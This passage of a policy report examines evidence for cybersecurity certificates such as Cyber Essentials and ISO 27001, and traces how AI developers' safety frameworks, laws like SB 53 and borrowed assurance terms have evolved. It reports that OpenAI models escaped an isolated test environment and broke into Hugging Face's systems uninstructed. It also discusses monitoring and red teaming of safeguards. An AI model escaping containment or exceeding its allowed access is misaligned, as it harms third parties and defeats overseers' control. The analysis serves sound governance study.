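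In 2023 the NCSC reported an earlier version of this figure, 80 per cent fewer claims among certified organisations than among uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. The policy comes free with certification, so it is unclear who the uncertified policyholders were. The insurer may also sell the same cover separately. If so, the figure compares organisations that got the insurance free with organisations that chose to pay for it, and those that expect to need insurance are more likely to pay. Some certified organisations also have larger policies elsewhere and would presumably claim on those after a serious attack. Both differences would lead certified organisations to claim less on this policy than uncertified ones, even if certification did not make them any safer.

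The figure's meaning has also changed as officials repeated it. The data cover organisations with a certificate, but the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* attributes the 92 per cent to companies "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place". The two groups differ because some companies have the controls but no certificate, and a certified company may have let its controls lapse since it filled in the questionnaire.

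### What the official evaluation measured

On the day of Clark's speech, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), an independent study by the consultancy Pye Tait. It is based mainly on two surveys. One received 606 responses from organisations with a current or lapsed certificate, invited by IASME and the companies that issue certificates. The other received 516 responses, nearly all by telephone, from organisations that had never had a certificate. Only 6 per cent of those telephoned took part. Pye Tait weighted the second survey's results to match the first in organisation size and location, but could not match the organisations in more detail.

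The consultants asked organisations about confidence and awareness rather than trying to measure whether certification reduced successful attacks, because attacks are infrequent and organisations may not disclose them. Among certificate holders, 82 per cent were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. But organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security. The consultants think these organisations were probably overconfident, and the certified ones could have been too.

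Certificate holders also said they would very probably have adopted the controls anyway, rating the likelihood between 8.4 and 9.2 on a scale from 1 to 10 for each of the five. Taken literally, these answers imply that certification changed little. The consultants reply that people may overestimate what they would have done, and some of their interviews support this. One large company with 500 to 600 machines nearing the end of their supported life said that nobody would have been tracking them without the scheme.

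Certified organisations look 12 times safer than others when measured by insurance claims, but twice as exposed when measured by reported attacks. In an earlier survey by the research company Britain Thinks, 50 per cent of certified organisations reported that attackers had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24 per cent of uncertified ones. Certified organisations probably notice more attacks, or face more of them because they have government contracts. Certification itself is unlikely to attract attackers.

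Clark also told the audience that organisations which require suppliers to hold the certificate "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". In the evaluation published that day, only 8 per cent of certificate holders said they had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers. Another 35 per cent had noticed no reduction, and 57 per cent found it too difficult to say.

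There is more evidence for the controls than for the certificate. DSIT cites two studies by Jose Such and colleagues, who took samples of 200 known flaws and worked out whether the controls would protect a typical small company. In the first, the controls dealt with 99 per cent of the flaws. In the second, they fully or partly dealt with 98.5 per cent of the 137 relevant flaws. Woods and Seymour object that the second study assumed companies patch promptly, which they often don't, and picked flaws at random, whereas attackers pick the most useful ones. The studies therefore show what the controls could do if a company always ran them well.

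The most useful evidence on outcomes may come from St. James's Place, a large pensions and investment company. IASME reports that the company required more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and then saw 80 per cent fewer security incidents. Certification was mandatory, so the group was not made up of careful businesses that had volunteered. An independent assessor had also tested their systems, so the result would fit the view that such testing determines whether certification improves security. However, IASME does not mention a comparison group, or explain how St. James's Place counted incidents or what else changed during the period.

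The scheme has reached few of the organisations it was meant for. About 31,000 held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1 per cent of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *Senior Execs Falling Short on Cyber-Attack Preparedness, NCSC Warns* (2025) reports that the number had risen to about 35,000 by May 2025, in a country with 5.5 million businesses. This low uptake weakens the argument for modest standards on the grounds that many organisations will adopt them. But nearly a third of large organisations are certified, a far higher share than among small ones. In a 2023 government survey, 20 per cent of all businesses also said they followed all five controls. If their answers were accurate, many more businesses follow the controls than hold a certificate.

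### ISO 27001

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and certification involves an outside auditor. IASME explains that an organisation using ISO 27001 assesses its own risks and decides how much risk to accept, whereas the British government made those judgements once for everyone in Cyber Essentials. An ISO 27001 certificate is therefore evidence that an organisation has a process for managing security, but weaker evidence of which defences it has.

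In a small DSIT sample of 53 organisations with ISO 27001 but no Cyber Essentials certificate, 42 per cent said they met only some of the five basic controls. A few may have had good reasons, such as using a different control for the same purpose. But a customer who assumes that ISO 27001, the more demanding certificate, includes the basics would often be wrong.

Companies use the standard to impress customers. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026) examined the websites of 97 Finnish technology companies, 35 of which had the certificate. The certified companies advertised it on their websites, in annual reports and in press releases, where they linked it to resilience and trust. They also took part in other security activities. Özmen and colleagues conclude that certification partly reflects abilities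 a company already has. They did not study breaches, so their results cannot show whether those abilities, or the certificate, made the companies safer.

### How a useless certificate can look effective

If careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, certified companies will have fewer breaches even if the certificate changes nothing. Statisticians call this selection. Suppose that each year 1 per cent of careful companies and 10 per cent of careless ones make an insurance claim, whether or not they are certified. If 90 per cent of certified companies are careful, compared with 30 per cent of uncertified ones, then 1.9 per cent of certified companies and 7.3 per cent of uncertified ones will make a claim.

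| Per 1,000 firms | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 900 | 300 |
| Claims by careful firms | 9 | 3 |
| Careless firms | 100 | 700 |
| Claims by careless firms | 10 | 70 |
| All claims | 19 | 73 |

Certified firms make 74 per cent fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones, although the certificate has not prevented any. Insurers would find no difference if they compared certified firms with equally careful uncertified ones, but they don't record how careful firms are.

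With these rates, selection alone cannot produce a gap of 92 per cent, because the gap would be only 90 per cent even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified firm careless. A certificate that itself cut its holders' claims by 69 per cent would raise the gap from 74 to 92 per cent. A certificate with a smaller effect could produce the same gap if careful and careless firms differed more than in the example. The 92 per cent figure is therefore compatible with the certificate having a large effect, a moderate effect or almost none.

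Holders' claims that they would have adopted the controls anyway suggest that selection into Cyber Essentials is strong. But 35 per cent of holders said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. These organisations were not necessarily more careful than others, although a company may need to be well run to win government contracts.

### What data would separate the two

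The timing of claims would help distinguish selection from a real effect. If the certificate in the example does nothing, firms that are about to get it already make few claims. If it accounts for the whole difference, those firms make as many claims as other uncertified firms until they get it, and fewer afterwards.

| Claims per 1,000 firms | Year before certification | Year after |
|---|---|---|
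| The certificate does nothing | 19 | 19 |
| The certificate explains the whole gap | 73 | 19 |

An insurer that covered firms before and after certification could run this test with records it already has. It would need to compare those firms with ones that certified later, to avoid crediting the certificate with a general fall in attacks. It would also need to account for firms that seek a certificate because they have just had a breach. Their records would probably improve the next year anyway, because an unusually bad year is rarely followed by another.

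Requiring suppliers to get the certificate in random order would be a more reliable test. Some of Britain's largest banks have agreed to explore a bigger role for Cyber Essentials in checking their suppliers. A bank with several thousand suppliers can hardly require them all to certify at once, so it could randomly choose which go first and compare incidents in the two groups during the first year. It could also randomly assign some suppliers to the basic certificate, which relies on a questionnaire, and others to Plus, which adds an assessor's test, to see whether the test reduces incidents further.

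A similar study of zero trust would have to measure how many systems each intruder reached and how many records were exposed, as well as the number of breaches. An adopter might lose as many passwords as before but suffer less damage each time. The study would also have to measure adoption from system logs instead of relying on the zero trust label.

Sample size is another obstacle. Suppose that 2 per cent of organisations have a breach each year, roughly the rate in the hospital data, and that zero trust reduces this to 1.5 per cent. A study would need about 10,800 organisations with zero trust, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year at the usual level of statistical significance. Enough organisations have Cyber Essentials certification for a study of that size. The US government has only about a hundred civilian agencies, so counting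 their breaches would probably not show whether the zero trust mandate worked.

Yearly tests of how many systems an ordinary employee's computer can reach would be more informative, because they would give a result for every agency. They would measure exposure to intruders rather than actual harm, but they would show whether each agency had changed its network.

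## How far AI safety frameworks and assurance terms have travelled

Zero trust took ten years to get from an analyst's paper to a NIST document, and another nine months to reach a presidential order. The leading doctrine on dangerous AI models went from one company's policy to a state law in two years. Companies set out this doctrine in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities in their models to required tests and safeguards. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union now expect the largest developers to have these frameworks but let them decide most of the content. In 2026 Anthropic removed the central promise from its framework, and OpenAI began to rewrite its own.

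### If a model can do this, then that safeguard

These frameworks began as conditional promises. The developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it as its models improve, and commits not to train or release a model with that capability until a particular safeguard is ready. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on such a rule, because it places little burden on developers until a model reaches that capability.

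In 2023, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous capabilities, were developing the idea of responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published its version that September, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous pathogens (Anthropic, 2023). Level 1 covered models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half the tasks in a test of whether it could gather resources and survive without human help.

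For level 3, Anthropic promised security that non-state attackers would be unlikely to defeat. It also promised not to release a level 3 model until experts had attacked it and found no risk of catastrophe. It left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training a level 3 model. If its ability to build models got ahead of its safeguards, it would "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic later called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

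Two details made Anthropic's 2023 policy hard to satisfy with paperwork alone. Complying with the higher levels might require Anthropic to show that attackers had failed to get catastrophic help from a model, "as opposed to merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". A footnote also ruled out justifying a catastrophic risk from Anthropic's model on the grounds that another company's model posed one.

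OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded models' risk from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Staff would grade each model before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. The company described its thresholds as speculative.

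Each company had written its own thresholds and would also run the tests and judge the results. In a post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) recalls hoping that others would copy the policy and that such policies would become industry standards or influence laws, and much of that happened.

### From Seoul to the statute book

In May 2024, at a summit South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for the risks it would consider intolerable before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below those thresholds. The commitments spread the if-then idea widely, but each company chose its own thresholds and nobody could penalise one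 that ignored them. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had started on similar terms.

The European Union went further with its AI Act, which obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, test their models adversarially, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out these duties in more detail. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act, and companies that don't follow it must show compliance some other way. Each signatory writes a framework with measurable risk tiers and its own criteria for acceptable risk, and may proceed with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

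California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The most demanding clause in New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this clause and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

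| | What a developer must publish or report | What it must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Its framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents | Compliance with the framework it wrote |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | The same |
| EU AI Act and code | A framework, model reports and serious incidents, mostly to the Commission and not the public | Lower systemic risk and adequate security, by criteria for acceptable risk that the developer sets |

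None of these laws specifies a capability that would require a developer to stop. The American laws mainly turn a company's own promises into legal duties. Officials can then act when a company breaks a promise, which makes the promises more reliable, but companies also have a reason to promise less.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is the nearest equivalent in AI to the regulator in Gujarat, which could act on honestly reported measurements.

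### One document for the law and another for the company

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code. The company said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the same purpose.

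A company may keep its legal framework separate from its voluntary one because legal definitions differ between jurisdictions and it does not want to rewrite its main policy whenever one of them changes. But SB 53 requires a company to follow only the framework it publishes under that law. If that framework contains fewer promises than the voluntary one, the remaining promises probably still depend on the company's word.

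The legal document can also cover more than the company's own policy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, arguing that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls that argument "entirely unpersuasive". The EU code, however, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The contents list of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation alongside those for cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

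### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The table shows how the promise to stop changed.

| Version | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To "pause the scaling" or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind |
| 2.2, May 2025 | A public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risk acceptable |
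| 3.4, July 2026 | To delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all competitors with comparable models have stronger safeguards than it does |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the second version in the table, came after the company had loosened several details. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of changes that in 2024 it found small breaches of its own rules, including a round of tests that finished three days late. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that hurrying made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define the tests for each level by the time its models reached the level below. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security had to stop, and it activated level 3 safeguards the same month. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and some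 of the reasons are good. But because Anthropic decides on changes to rules it has to follow itself, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change fixes a flaw in the policy or just makes it easier to comply with.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Williams and Freund, two researchers writing for the research centre GovAI, describe it in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as the most significant update yet. Anthropic gave three reasons for it:

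- Tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and newer models were available by the time such studies finished.
- Governments had moved slowly and now gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
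- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that the most capable models would need. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while careless ones went on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic could have kept its earlier promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

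Anthropic thinks this situation is likely enough to prepare for, but it is the main one in which the new policy doesn't commit the company to delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. It may also now justify going ahead partly because other companies' models pose similar risks, a kind of comparison that the 2023 footnote ruled out. To do so, it must explain its analysis and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

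Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI developer's safety promises were worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objects that revising a policy as one learns is "drastically different" from having promised to follow it only if others did the same.

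The critics read the 2023 text more accurately, since it used the word "commit" for the pause and rejected comparisons with rivals. But the policy was more than a label while it lasted. Anthropic reports that it developed increasingly accurate filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because of the level 3 requirements, and that some competitors have built similar ones. Anthropic also rewrote the policy openly, unlike a vendor that quietly puts "zero trust" on a login page. The unchanged name is the larger problem, because a customer or legislator who remembers a Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise to pause may think the promise still stands.

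### Reports, grades and reviewers

Anthropic has replaced the fixed commitments with a published roadmap of safety goals, and it grades its own progress. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place, and whether the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, so they can object if the public version is misleading.

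Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. It must also get one whenever the Trust asks, although that review may stay private. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the Trust's approval. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on work from similar companies, and they may publish criticism. As written, these rules are more careful than most of the certification schemes described earlier, but the company still chooses its reviewers and no authority has to act on their findings.

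Separately, a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", as in the kind of audit Power described.

Much depends on the definition of "highly capable", which has been difficult to settle. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if models would otherwise improve ninefold in a year, by a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, they would have to improve 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much.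 Four months later, in an amended securities filing, the company said it had met the threshold on the basis of what it expected from future models.

### OpenAI reaches its top threshold

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still required the company to "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical level, until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. The new version tightened some thresholds and loosened others.

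| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical level in cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Does so "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Help that lets anyone make a known chemical or biological weapon | Critical | No longer listed as Critical; help for people with basic training is High |
| Critical level in AI research | Conducts research by itself, such as finding a way to halve the computing needed | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time for several months |
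| Consequence of Critical | No further development unless safeguards reduce the risk to High | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework has a cybersecurity threshold that is easier to reach, which makes the framework stricter, and a research threshold that is harder to reach. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better than the old one. But it found that the sections on safeguards mostly did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

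OpenAI faced a real test of the halt clause 16 months later. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model in development. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The company was also dealing with an accident in which other OpenAI models had escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face.

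OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that by 18 August the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its next models for two weeks. It was also holding back its largest planned training run. Some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met the new requirements. OpenAI extended its automatic monitoring to all such training and testing in which its more capable models used tools. The monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitored.

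On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that a broad release would follow soon, but that only a limited group of testers could use the model's full power.

OpenAI changed its practice at real expense, but whether it obeyed its own clause depends on how one reads the clause. The clause lifts the halt once the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI defined its stronger security requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face accident, when Astra already existed. A supporter can say the clause worked as intended, because the work that failed the new standard stopped. A critic can answer that a company with a model to sell wrote the standard, decided the model met it, and was preparing a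 release within 25 days of its first warning.

By then, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage, from isolated environments during research to protection against misuse after release. Safeguards at each stage may suit the risk better than a rule about release, because the Hugging Face accident happened during testing. But outsiders will find it hard to tell when a company has broken such a policy unless it states a condition for stopping.

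### Four borrowed terms

AI developers support their frameworks with terms from older fields. In those fields, somebody usually sets the rules for a practice or can at least observe the result. The table shows how far the same is true when the terms are used in AI.

| Term | Field of origin | Who may claim it for AI | Who checks | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Military exercises, then computer security | Anyone | Usually nobody | Product and label |
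| Safety case | Nuclear power, offshore oil, defence | Anyone | Mostly the developer's own staff | Doctrine, in some company policies |
| Third-party audit | Company accounts | Anyone who hires an outsider | Nobody licenses auditors of frontier models | Doctrine, with a few early examples |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Quality and security management | An organisation with a certificate | A certification body | Standard, product and label |

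Frontier safety frameworks have reached the mandate stage, but no detailed standard specifies which thresholds developers should use. Zero trust, by contrast, had a standard before it was mandated.

### Red teaming

In Cold War exercises, American officers played the Soviet side, or "red", to find weaknesses in their own plans. Computer security adopted the term "red teaming" for a simulated attack on a real organisation. The team gets a goal that it will clearly either meet or miss, such as reaching the payroll server, and may use any agreed route, including tricking the staff. Most defenders usually don't know about the exercise, so it also tests whether they notice the attack.

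AI developers use "red teaming" more broadly than security teams do. It can mean employees typing hostile requests into a chatbot for an afternoon, another model generating thousands of such requests, or biologists spending weeks trying to extract instructions for a weapon. A model has no single target, such as a payroll server, so the testers must first decide what counts as success. If they find no serious problems, the model may be safe, or they may have lacked the time, skill or access to find them.

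Governments have helped spread the term "red teaming". President Biden's 2023 order on AI directed OMB to advise agencies on external testing, including red teaming of generative systems. It also required developers of the largest models to report red-team results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing and gives red teaming as an example, but sets no minimum level of effort.

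Companies also sell red teaming. HackerOne, which connects organisations with freelance hackers, offers it as a service, and Microsoft has an "AI Red Teaming Agent" that runs automated attacks on a customer's system. Such tools make basic testing affordable for companies that would otherwise do none, as defenders of diluted doctrines would expect. They also let a company run one automated scan and truthfully report that it has red-teamed its chatbot. A more informative report would state how many hours the testers spent, what access they had, and what they tried and failed to do. Anthropic aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them, a goal that others could at least measure.

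### Safety cases

A safety case must support its argument with evidence, and it applies only to a particular use of a system in a particular setting. Safety cases are well established in Britain's nuclear industry. After the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation. The operator writes it because it knows the installation best, but may not run the installation until the safety regulator has accepted the case.

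Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had written a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found the case full of errors. Many of the people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so writing the case became a formality. An independent adviser took part but did not prevent this.

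In AI, "safety case" mostly describes a style of reasoning within companies. Google DeepMind, which published its framework in May 2024, reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds. Anthropic revised its own framework in 2024, replacing fixed tests with an affirmative argument that a model was far enough from a threshold, and credited safety cases as an inspiration. In the 2026 version, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not cause particular harms.

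This flexibility is useful because fixed tests go out of date quickly and a list of controls may miss the real danger. However, Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. For an oil platform, the regulator decides whether the argument is acceptable. Under SB 53, a developer describes how it assesses risk, but it can release the model without an official accepting its argument.

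### Third-party audits

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published accounting standards and signs an opinion that investors rely on. The company pays the auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that Murdoch and colleagues found among security laboratories. But auditors need a licence, and since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s a US oversight board has inspected the firms that audit listed companies.

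Frontier AI has no comparable licence, no agreed standard to audit against and no body that inspects the auditors. The phrase can refer to a contractor who tests a finished model for a few days, a researcher who reads confidential risk assessments, or the yearly check of Anthropic's procedures. Testing a model shows some of what it can do, while an audit in the financial sense would establish whether the company's statements are true. Anthropic admits that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the reviews it wants, and it describes its own as an experiment. METR (formerly ARC Evals) has reviewed some of Anthropic's reports.

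The laws require little outside assessment. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks but does not require an audit. The EU code calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it also means that the shortage reduces what a developer has to do.

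### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, does for AI what ISO 27001 does for information security. It requires an organisation to write a policy, assign responsibility, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls, and review the results. An organisation seeking certification picks and pays a certification body, which audits this process and issues the certificate. National accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what certifiers of AI management systems must be able to do.

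Of the four terms, this one has the clearest rules about who may use it, but its content is less suited to frontier models. A company that sells software for sorting job applications can hold the same certificate as one that trains the most capable models, and the certificate does not show whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone attack a power grid. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for some of their services. The certificate is good evidence that these companies manage AI by a documented process.

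Companies already sell help with getting the certificate. Vanta, which makes software for passing security audits, offers a product that collects the evidence an auditor will want. Private buyers have begun to ask for the certificate, and Microsoft has written it into its requirements for some suppliers of AI systems. Small suppliers will probably treat such a requirement as British contractors treated Cyber Essentials, as something they must meet to win a contract.

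### Levels of assurance and licensed verifiers

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded an institute for AI auditing, and several colleagues proposed four AI assurance levels that would grade the outside checks on a company rather than the company itself. At the lowest level, outsiders audit particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. A high level would mean that outsiders had strong reason to believe what the developer said about a model, but not that the model was safe.

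This would fix a problem with the term "third-party audit", which covers both a brief test and a deep investigation. It could also repeat a problem with CISA's maturity model, in which every organisation has a level and careless summaries omit it. Buyers and regulators would have to ask for a particular level, and auditors would need access that developers have been slow to give.

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that did not pass that year, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Campaigners for similar schemes call these certifiers independent verification organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic both support outside judgement in principle. OpenAI wants stronger public institutions that can test models before release and support independent assessments. Anthropic writes that third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to argue that their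 systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

SB 813 would have given a certified developer some protection in lawsuits over harm from its models. Companies would have had a reason to volunteer for certification, and approved verifiers could have updated their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. But developers would have chosen among competing verifiers, as makers of security products choose among laboratories, and the state would have had to be willing to withdraw approval from a lax one. Otherwise, a developer could have used a weak certificate in court, much as American employers used grievance procedures that judges had not examined.

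## What the zero trust record predicts for AI, and where the comparison fails

The zero trust record supports five predictions about AI. The table gives each one a date and a result that would refute it. Without these, people who hold any of the three views could explain almost any outcome afterwards. "Large developers" are the companies that train the most capable models, which the Californian, New York and European laws cover. The cut-off figures are arbitrary but definite enough for someone else to apply.

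| Prediction for the end of 2028 | Basis in the zero trust record | What would refute it | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers will have failed to carry out at least a quarter of the safety promises they had published by the end of 2026 | Twenty of 22 agencies wrote full plans, while changes to their systems came slowly | Outsiders with access to company records sample the promises and find more than three-quarters in force | Labels displace practice |
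| Most outside reviews will rely mainly on documents, data and interviews that the developer provides | GAO graded agencies' plans, but no federal audit counted the requests that pass a policy check | In at least half of the reviews from 2028, the reviewers tried to defeat safeguards in use | Labels displace practice |
| Developers will comply more often with duties that an outsider can test than with duties in broad terms | Agencies moved their websites to HTTPS faster than they rebuilt their networks | Regulators find equal or better compliance with the broad duties | The method of checking decides |
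| Most companies that cite a graded scale for AI assurance will leave out their grade | An agency can place itself on CISA's scale without doing anything new | Most of them state the grade | Labels displace practice |
| Where no law requires incident reports, most data on harm will come from developers | Sellers funded or produced much of the evidence on security controls | Independent researchers produce most of the data there | The method of checking decides |

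All three views allow for a gap between plans and practice in the first few years, so telling them apart may depend on how that gap changes. If it narrows at all companies, including those nobody checks, weak frameworks will have raised the minimum. If it narrows only where outsiders can test companies and punish failures, the method of checking matters most. If it stays just as wide with or without such outside checks, that would be the best evidence that labels displace practice.

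### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House, including promises on red teaming, public reporting and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence of each. A company scored a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

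The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its models. Wang and colleagues also note that some of the companies largely do not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them. The 17 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the weights were insecure, and better evidence of a fault in the scheme's design. The White House set up no way to monitor the promises, so outsiders could not tell a company that quietly kept its word from one that did nothing.

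The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and had signed in the first round. This fits the idea that late adopters take up a practice mainly for appearance. However, the early signatories were also among the companies with the most advanced models, so more of the promises applied to them. Apple also had only about five months between signing and the end of the search.

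### Frameworks that promise little

A company can keep every promise in its safety framework and still do little if it promised little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A hypothetical company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could improve a lot by adopting each other's practices.

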